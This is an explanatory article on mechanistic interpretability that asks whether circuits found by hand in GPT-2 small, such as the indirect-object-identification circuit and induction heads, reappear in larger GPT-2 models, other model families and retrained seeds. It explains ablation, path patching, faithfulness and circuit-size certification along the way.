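# Do Circuits Found by Hand in Small Language Models Reappear in Larger Models and Other Families?

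## What it means for a circuit to reappear in another model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next word. Training sets its parameters, about a hundred million of them in a small model and many billions in a large one, and no programmer decides what any single parameter is for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes these scores. The usual result is a circuit, which is a small set of the model's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task.

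Between 2022 and 2024, researchers worked out a few circuits by hand, mostly in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. If the same circuits appear in other models, months of work on one small network also tell us something about large ones. Otherwise, researchers have to investigate each new model separately. But "the same circuit" can mean several things, and two papers that seem to contradict each other may only be using the phrase differently.

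### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model in terms of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. The sum starts as the token's vector, and every component adds its output to it. Components affect each other only through this sum. A component in layer 2 can influence one in layer 9 because its output stays in the sum unless a component in between cancels it.

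Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. The first half of a head's work is where it looks. The head compares a query vector, computed from the current position, with a key vector computed from each position so far, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The other half is what it writes: it computes a value vector from each position, mixes these according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. In symbols, if $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$

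$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right).$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word but have opposite effects on the output. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads raise the score of the name they attend to and others lower it. Attention patterns are easy to plot, but they show only where a head attends, which isn't enough to identify its function.

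The MLP, or feed-forward block, follows the attention heads in each layer. It processes each token position separately, so it can transform information but can't move it between positions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that MLPs make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that they had made little progress in understanding them. This is one reason circuits found by hand consist mostly of heads.

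After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

### Four measurements on one sentence

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should answer "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Their methods became the field's standard tools.

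The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits. The average probability of the correct name is only 49%, though, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names.

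Direct logit attribution measures how much one head contributes directly to that choice. Because the final stream is a sum, a researcher can project a single head's output at the last position onto the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John". The result is approximate because there is a normalisation step before the unembedding. A head that adds 2 to Mary's logit and nothing to John's contributes 2 to the difference. The method misses indirect effects, so a head that only changes where another head attends may score close to zero and still be essential.

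Ablation removes a head's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. Wang and colleagues found that setting the head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This average preserves the information that a name belongs in this place, but not which name occurred twice. If the logit difference on the John and Mary sentence then collapses, the model needed that head. A small drop is only weak evidence that the model didn't need it, since other heads sometimes compensate.

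Path patching tests one connection at a time. Suppose head X affects the answer only by changing which tokens head Y attends to. The researcher runs the model on the John and Mary sentence, but feeds Y's query the output that X produced on the three-name sentence and leaves X's other effects unchanged. The logit difference falls, whereas patching the direct path from X to the logits does not change it. With many such tests, the researcher can map the circuit's connections.

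Researchers then check the whole circuit for faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's performance remains when they ablate everything outside it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ablate by substituting activations from a sentence with the roles reversed ("...Mary gave a drink to"), rather than averages over sentences with three different names. They accept the smallest circuit that retains at least 80% of performance. Because these methods vary between papers, their faithfulness percentages are hard to compare directly.

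### Three simple heads

Three kinds of head come up so often that they need exact definitions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) detects them, as earlier work did, by feeding the model a block of random tokens twice. Let the block be "red fish moon cup", so that the model sees

red fish moon cup red fish moon cup

and consider position 5, the second "red". A previous-token head looks one position back, to "cup". A duplicate-token head looks at the earlier copy of the current token, the "red" at position 1. An induction head looks at the token that followed the earlier copy, the "fish" at position 2, and raises the score of "fish" as the next token. For a block of length $T$ and a current position $p$, the three targets are $p-1$, $p-T$ and $p-T+1$.

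The induction pattern, which researchers write as A B ... A → B, takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head at position 2 looks back at "red" and adds to the stream at position 2 the information that the previous token was "red". In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 5 matches any position whose predecessor was "red". It matches position 2 because the key there now contains what the previous-token head added, and the induction head copies "fish" from that position into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in attention-only models with two layers. Models with one layer don't develop it, since the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

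In the John and Mary sentence, an induction head at the second "John" attends to the word after the first "John", which is "and". Predicting "and" would be useless here, but according to Wang and colleagues, the circuit uses the head's output as a signal of where the first "John" stood. A head that fits the textbook description of an induction head can therefore serve a function which that description doesn't include.

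### One small model and the families compared with it

GPT-2 small has public weights and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough to test every one. Wang and colleagues also defended studying a single model by comparing it to a model organism in biology. They argued that a detailed account of one narrow case should reveal phenomena that hold more widely. This is reasonable, but it assumes that mechanisms recur across models, which is the claim that needs testing.

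Since then, existing work on GPT-2 small has led to more work on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose IOI on GPT-2 small partly because it could compare its results with published work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) ran its main experiments on models about a hundred times larger, but used GPT-2 small for an outside check because other researchers had already established the roles of its heads.

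The later comparisons draw on these families:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Design differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M (small, medium, large) | Adds position information to the residual stream; every head has its own keys and values |
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | Rotary positions; heads and MLP of a layer work in parallel; public checkpoints from throughout training |
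| OLMo, OLMoE | 1B; 7B, with 1B active per token | OLMoE has 64 alternative MLPs ("experts") per layer and uses eight for each token |
| Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 | 8B; 7B | Rotary positions; grouped-query attention |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B | As Llama, but half the layers attend only to nearby text |
| Chinchilla | 70B | By far the largest; its weights are not public |
| Mamba, RWKV | 130M to 2.8B; 169M to 14B | Recurrent: a fixed-size memory, updated token by token, replaces attention over earlier tokens |

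Rotary position embeddings could change the algorithm a circuit uses. GPT-2 adds each token's position to the residual stream, where any component can use it, while rotary models apply position only when comparing queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues note a second way to build induction heads that works when positions are in the residual stream but is unavailable in rotary models.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share keys and values. In a group of four, for example, each head computes its own queries, but all four use the same keys and values. The heads can still attend to different positions. At any given position, they all read the same value vector, which each head then transforms with its own output matrix. An experiment that changes the shared keys or values changes them for the whole group, so a single head is a less natural unit in Llama than in GPT-2.

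### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that circuits recur predates the work on language models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of image-recognition networks, proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". This was the third of three claims, all presented as speculative. A feature here is a direction in a network's activations that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve. The study reported curve detectors in four vision architectures.

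Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. They said better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation wouldn't be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same photographs but are different features. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each separately. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an outcome between these two.

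### Three levels of correspondence

The weakest claim worth making is *same component type*, meaning that the other model contains a head that behaves like the original on a test unrelated to the task. The repeated random block is one such test. Another is Wang and colleagues' copy score, which passes the vector for a name through a head's $W_V$ and $W_O$, as though the head attended only to that name, and checks whether the name is among the five top-scoring tokens. It is more than 95% of the time for the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. Such tests are easy to run, but they don't show whether the model uses the head for the task at all.

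*Same causal role* means that the task depends on the component, which only an ablation can show. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran IOI on Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which rank the right name first on 90.4% and 87.8% of prompts. Both models have previous-token heads. Ablating them lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points and raised OLMo's by 6. The paper is a single-author preprint, and removing heads from early layers can do general damage largely unrelated to the task, so the 82-point drop may overstate how much the task depends on these heads. However, the general damage would have to be large to explain the whole difference between the models.

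*Same algorithm* is a stricter level still. The parts must also be connected in the same way, each passing on the same kind of information. The usual evidence is path patching, which is laborious. Tigges and colleagues rely on this level when they report that individual heads in Pythia models change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. They searched for circuits only in models up to 2.8 billion parameters because of the compute required, although the family goes up to 12 billion.

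A circuit can reappear at any of these levels with a different number of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds that induction depends on two very specialised heads in OLMo 1B, four in OLMoE, and six or more in Pythia 1B.

Nor does any level require the same head numbers. Papers write heads as layer.head, counting from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10. A layer simply adds up the outputs of its heads. Swap heads 3 and 8, weights and all, and the model computes exactly what it did before, so the second number carries no information across models. The first depends on how many layers the model has. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they show the induction pattern, and the top five are:

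- GPT-2 small (12 layers): 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10
- GPT-2 medium (24 layers): 7.2, 9.9, 11.1, 12.1, 18.5
- GPT-2 large (36 layers): 16.0, 16.9, 17.4, 19.4, 22.17
- GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 12 layers: 6.1, 6.6, 8.0, 8.1, 8.8

The one shared label, 7.2, is a coincidence, because it refers to a head past the middle of GPT-2 small but to one in the first third of GPT-2 medium. Relative depth is a somewhat better guide to which heads correspond, since most of these heads are near the middle of their networks.

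Equal accuracy does not establish that two models match at any of the three levels. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Language models also vary. GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the IOI answer, while five retrained models of the same design need two each, although all six have accuracy between 98.9% and 99.8%.

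The reported accuracy of GPT-2 small varies between papers. Wang and colleagues report that it prefers the right name on 99.3% of sentences, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy, and Xu reports a preference for the right name on just 57% and concludes that the model can't do the task. Differences in prompts and scoring probably account for much of this variation. He and colleagues' figures, measured on 2,048 prompt pairs, agree with those of Wang and colleagues, and Xu's claim looks like the outlier.

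Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, instead divides the question into five axes along which a finding might generalise. The functional axis is whether components do the same thing, which covers both same component type and same causal role. The relational axis is how components interact, which is close to same algorithm. The other three are positional (where in the network a component sits), developmental (when in training it appears) and configurational (whether it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations). Trott considers the functional axis probably the only one strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. Agreement on the other axes makes the match more convincing.

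The configurational axis corresponds to none of the three levels and can give a different answer from them. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for a "core", a small set of directions in the activations that controls the IOI answer. Flipping the core reverses the model's choice of name in GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The models are similar in this respect, but quite different heads could write to such a core, so the result doesn't establish which components produce the answer or how they connect.

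Trott compared previous-token heads on the positional and developmental axes, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the runs, after roughly two billion training tokens, but the layer they appeared in varied considerably. He identified the heads by attention pattern alone and did not test what the models used them for. The study therefore supports the claim that the models share a type of component, but it does not show whether that component plays the same causal role in each.

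## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium

A person could complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same thing, using 26 attention heads that fall into seven classes. They traced the circuit backwards, using path patching to find first the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the early layers. The circuit is easier to follow forwards, in the order the model computes the answer.

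### From the repeated name to the answer

The process starts at the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". A parallel route uses induction, with 2.2 and 4.11 as the previous-token heads and 5.5 and 6.9 as the induction heads. The attention patterns are less distinct in 0.10, a weak duplicate-token head, and in 5.8 and 5.9, which are weak induction heads. Both routes record in the residual stream at the second "John" that this name has occurred before and where.

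S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 then carry this information to the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. On average, they place about half of their attention on the second "John", and the information they copy from it changes the name-mover heads' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced this contribution with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

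The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals. One is the identity of the repeated name, and the other is the position where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong name. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ (position) and $S_{\text{tok}}$ (identity) equal 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it points to the wrong name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. Inverting the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

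Adding words to the start of the sentence made almost no difference, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two "John"s rather than their absolute positions. This could matter for rotary models, where heads can't copy positions from the residual stream.

In the last step, name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend from the final "to" to the earlier names. Because the S-inhibition heads have changed the name-mover heads' queries, most of this attention (0.59 on average) goes to "Mary", and the name-mover heads copy that name into the prediction. Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have similar attention patterns but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

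To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, the researchers removed all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little became the main contributors, and the negative heads became less negative, with head 10.7 beginning to push the output towards "Mary".

Wang and colleagues called eight of the newly important heads backup name movers, but only four behave much like ordinary name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two do neither. The number eight is partly arbitrary, because the researchers kept every head that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They guess that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

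### How much the 26 heads explain

The circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's, which Wang and colleagues report as 87% faithfulness. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup, negative and blurry heads, comes within 0.1. So faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

The researchers therefore added a test of completeness. Suppose a model contained two identical circuits for a task, either of which was enough. Someone who found only one of them would measure perfect faithfulness and miss half the mechanism. To catch this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$, and compared the average logit differences $F$ that remained:

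$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

A complete circuit would keep this gap small for every choice of $K$. The gap was small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the set with the largest gap, adding one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets that produced large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The circuit is therefore missing some of what GPT-2 small does on this task.

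The third test, minimality, checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a setting in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. This threshold is low, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

All of these tests leave the MLPs intact. Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any later one alone has little effect, but ablating all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads need the MLPs in order to work, and the paper doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

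Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the circuit more strictly by checking whether it makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 sentences. When the ablated heads' outputs were replaced with averages, as in Wang and colleagues' work, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct name.

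The ablation method also affected faithfulness, measured on a scale from 0 (an empty circuit) to 1 (the full model). Faithfulness was 0.956 when the replacement values were averages but 0.644 when they came from individual three-name sentences.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the circuit was missing. Restoring 63 combinations of a head and a position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a fresh test set, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. One missing influence was the object being handed over. When the researchers gave the added heads information about a "snack" instead of the original object, the circuit switched back to the correct name on 107 of 137 recovered errors.

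Wang and colleagues' circuit mostly explains how GPT-2 small gets the answer right. A second model could reach correct answers the same way and still make errors for different reasons.

### Tracing the circuit in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small, and 384 heads. In a preliminary look at it, Wang and colleagues again found that a sparse set of heads directly affected the logits. But not all of these heads attended to the two names, so they suspected the larger model did something more complex. They didn't trace the circuit further.

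In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. They used the larger model because they wanted to compare IOI with a second task that GPT-2 small performs badly. On all 1,000 of their IOI prompts, GPT-2 medium gave the correct name a higher probability than the incorrect one.

Their path patching followed the original procedure in three rounds. They first patched from each head to the logits, which identified the mover heads. Patching to the movers' queries then led to three inhibition heads, and patching to the inhibition heads' values led to duplicate-token and induction heads. In their explanation of the method, the altered prompts swap the roles of the two names, whereas Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names. Patching a head therefore adds evidence for the wrong name as well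 as removing evidence for the right one, so the effect sizes in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

| Class | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Not listed separately |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0; 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
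| Negative | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Not listed separately |

(In one appendix the third inhibition head of GPT-2 medium appears as 13.14, probably a slip.)

Merullo and colleagues conclude that every component of the original circuit is active in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences. The evidence is good for the main path, which reaches the strictest level of correspondence. GPT-2 medium contains heads of the same types, and the answer depends on them. They also connect in the same way, with duplicate detection feeding the values of the inhibition heads, which change the queries of the movers. The proportions differ, with more movers and fewer inhibition heads. The one negative head also has a different effect. It lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model.

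The claim about *every* component is harder to accept in full. Researchers can detect backup heads only by removing the main name movers, and Merullo and colleagues report no such experiment. They also don't give faithfulness, completeness or minimality figures for the GPT-2 medium circuit, or separate the position signal from the identity signal. GPT-2 medium may rely on the two signals in different proportions than GPT-2 small does, or heads outside the circuit may contribute a good part of its answer. The results therefore don't settle Wang and colleagues' remark about heads that don't attend to the names.

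*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* gives some independent support for the order of the steps, though not for the heads. It found one core at the repeated name and another at the final word, and flipping either one alone reversed the answer. The first core was most effective in earlier layers and the second in later ones, as expected if the model first detects the repetition and then uses it to select a name.

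### A second task with most of the same heads

A circuit that recurs in a second GPT-2 model could still be useful only for sentences about two people and a gift. Merullo and colleagues tested this possibility with Colored Objects, a simplified version of a task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt describes three objects on a table, for example a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour.

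GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours in the question, but it is correct only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

GPT-2 medium's circuit for the colour task resembles its IOI circuit at the beginning and the end. At the beginning, duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "pencil" attend to the first "pencil" or to the word after it. At the end, mover heads copy a colour into the prediction. The most important are 15.14 and 16.15, which account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference. Both are also movers in the IOI circuit.

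The two circuits differ in the middle, where the model uses content-gatherer heads for Colored Objects instead of the inhibition heads it uses for IOI. Other researchers had described content-gatherer heads in Chinchilla 70B. In GPT-2 medium they are mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15. They attend from the final position to the question, above all to the repeated name of the object, and their output leads the mover heads towards a colour, whereas in IOI the repeated word leads the movers away from a name. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at about 50%.

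For each task, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads in each round of path patching. The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. The three inhibition heads and the negative head were only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify this overlap, and that the field has no settled rule for which components belong to a circuit. They chose 2% as the smallest cutoff that included the heads they had already identified in both tasks, and a different cutoff could give a different percentage. The count also leaves out the connections between heads and treats all heads equally, although 18.5 matters much more for IOI and 15.14 matters most for Colored Objects. Only seven of the 32 heads differ, but they include all the heads that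 determine which word the movers copy.

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced two tasks that they expected to be less similar: completing a date with a later year and naming a country's capital. Of the 18 components in the later-year circuit, three (17%) also appear in the IOI circuit and four (22%) in the Colored Objects circuit. The capitals circuit has 16 components and shares four (25%) with each of those two circuits.

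These percentages are shares of a single circuit, while the 78% is a share of all the heads in either circuit. The 25 common heads make up 86% or 89% of a single circuit, so the contrast is larger than it first looks. But the two comparison circuits also include MLPs, which the IOI and Colored Objects circuits leave out. Counting only attention heads, the capitals circuit has four of its seven in common with the other two tasks, because it also uses mover heads to copy out the answer.

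IOI and Colored Objects probably have much more in common than either has with the later-year task. Their overlap of about 78% shouldn't be assumed for other pairs of tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects after noticing that its solution looked similar to IOI's. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reasonably concludes from this study and a related one that reuse can occur, but that nobody should presume it will or won't in a new setting.

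### Switching the missing heads back on

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects but do not help with the task. They attend to all three colours in the question and to the answer in the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. Replacing their output with their output on another prompt improves the logit difference by 1 to 3%.

If these heads reduce the movers' attention to a word in IOI, they should do the same for a wrong colour, provided they attend to it. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and negative head 19.1 to split their attention at the final position equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% with only the negative head.

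The researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could reach 93.7% by itself. The result for the negative head is also weak evidence about the circuit. The head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the two wrong answers should help.

Most of the inhibition heads' effect has to pass through other heads, so if the connection from IOI still works in this task, the intervention should change where the movers attend. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the intervention reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or increased. The movers' direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled.

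Inhibition head 12.3 also lowers word scores directly, but by too little to explain the gain. The gain is therefore good evidence that the link from inhibition heads to movers is a reusable part of GPT-2 medium that works even on prompts where the model fails to use it.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that failure may occur because information about which object the question concerns reaches the inhibition heads too late for them to use it. The content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12, the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, and heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. A deeper model, with more layers left after the content gatherers, might therefore succeed without help. They present this as speculation and didn't test it.

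They also briefly examined the two larger GPT-2 models, comparing the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the logits in each task. In GPT-2 large, IOI and Colored Objects shared five of the ten, all of them mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, the two tasks shared none.

Yet the roles partly persisted in XL. Of its ten IOI heads, four also behaved as movers on Colored Objects and a fifth behaved as a negative head on both tasks, although none of the five was among the ten most important heads for Colored Objects. The analysis covered only the first round of path patching, so it doesn't show whether inhibition heads or content gatherers direct the movers in these models. Merullo and colleagues attribute the falling overlap to larger models having more possible ways to reach an answer, which makes two tasks less likely to use exactly the same heads.

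## The same task in models trained again from scratch

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two models with the same design and training data but different seeds end up with different weights, although they usually perform about equally well. If the circuit for a task also changes from seed to seed, a difference between the circuits in GPT-2 and Llama may have nothing to do with the models' designs. Differences between families should therefore be compared with the variation between seeds.

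### Five more copies of GPT-2 small

Researchers in Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) trained five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. They used the same recipe and the same text, a public imitation of OpenAI's training data, and changed only the random seed. In their preprint, He and colleagues compared how these five models and OpenAI's original perform IOI.

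Their experiment uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. In the base prompt John gives the drink, so the answer is "Mary". In the donor prompt Mary gives it, so the answer is "John". The researchers choose a set of heads $S$, run the base prompt, and replace the outputs of those heads at the final word with their outputs on the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers "John". Its success rate over many pairs is $\mu_S$, and the set is sufficient if this rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set:

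$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}.$$

This definition of a circuit is narrower than the one behind Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. The swap happens only at the final word, so it can't identify the heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". A sufficient set also couldn't do the task alone. The rest of the model keeps running, and the swapped heads have to outweigh any remaining evidence for "Mary" from the other heads.

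He and colleagues shortlisted the 14 heads with the largest individual effects in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. In case the shortlist had missed something, they also tested every head in the whole model individually and all 10,296 pairs of heads.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
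| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 | 2 |

In each retrained model, exactly one pair of heads passes the 0.9 threshold, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. No pair comes close in OpenAI's model, where the smallest set that passes is three of the four S-inhibition heads. This fits the published circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads redirect all the name movers, while swapping one name mover leaves the others unchanged.

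The heads' roles in the retrained models are less certain, since Wang and colleagues classified heads only in OpenAI's model. In that model, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. By analogy, each pair in the retrained models might be one S-inhibition head and one name mover. It could also be two S-inhibition heads, one of them in a later layer than usual. The swap doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

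The largest gap in the table is between OpenAI's model and the five Mistral models, but the seed may not be the cause. OpenAI used different text and a different training recipe. The Mistral models also divide their attention scores by a number that grows with the layer, and OpenAI's model doesn't. Only the comparison among the five Mistral models isolates the effect of the seed.

Those five all have a circuit size of two at the 0.9 threshold, but at 0.95 the models from seeds 49 and 343 need three heads, while the other three still need two. He and colleagues followed seed 21 through the second half of its training, when its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The success rate of its best pair of heads fell from 95.8% to 93.7%, then rose to 96.3% by the end, so its circuit size at the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two. A difference of one head can therefore appear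 within a single training run.

### What a finite number of interventions can certify

He and colleagues study more broadly which claims about a mechanism an experiment can settle, and how many trials that takes. For example, an experiment can certify that some pair of heads in a model has a success rate above 0.9 only if the results would look different in every model for which that claim is false. The researchers measure this with $D^*$, the average information that one trial gives against the closest such model. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, a procedure that accepts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$ needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

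For seed 81, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the closest false case is a pair that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. This gives

$$D^* = 0.975 \ln\frac{0.975}{0.9} + 0.025 \ln\frac{0.025}{0.1} \approx 0.043.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the minimum is about 70 interventions. He and colleagues' procedure took a median of 391, partly because it had to find the right set among 106 candidates. For seed 343, whose pair is half a percentage point above the threshold, it took 72,728. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold.

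Most researchers don't use such a procedure. They measure success on a batch of prompts and infer the circuit from the result. When He and colleagues simulated this practice, they found that a researcher using 100 prompts would accept a claim that was false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16%.

The paper's table is exact for the 2,048 pairs tested, but the success rate over all possible prompts could easily differ by 0.7 percentage points. On a new set of prompts, the circuit sizes at the 0.9 threshold could therefore each be one higher for OpenAI's model and for seeds 49 and 343.

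Showing that three heads is the minimum takes much more work than finding three that suffice, because it means ruling out every head on its own and every pair. In a separate test on instruction-tuned models, ruling out the individual heads took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited in those models, and 89% of the certificates took about as many resources as they had predicted. So certifying circuit sizes is feasible in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. But a certificate shows only that a set of heads is sufficient on a given kind of prompt, so two models could both have certified pairs of heads that work in different ways.

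### Which heads have a counterpart in another run

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in retrained models without choosing a task. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. They trained 50 models of each kind, except for the two 12-layer kinds, which had five models each. Those two kinds have the architecture of GPT-2 small.

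Head numbers are arbitrary, so the researchers had to match heads by what they do. They ran 100 prompts through two models and recorded each head's attention weights as a table, with one entry for each pair of tokens. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two heads' tables, which is 1 if the attention patterns are proportional and 0 if the heads never attend to the same places. For a head $h$ in one model, the match in another model is the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer:

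$$s(h) = \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p=1}^{100} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}(p)\big).$$

A head's stability is the average of this score over all the other runs.

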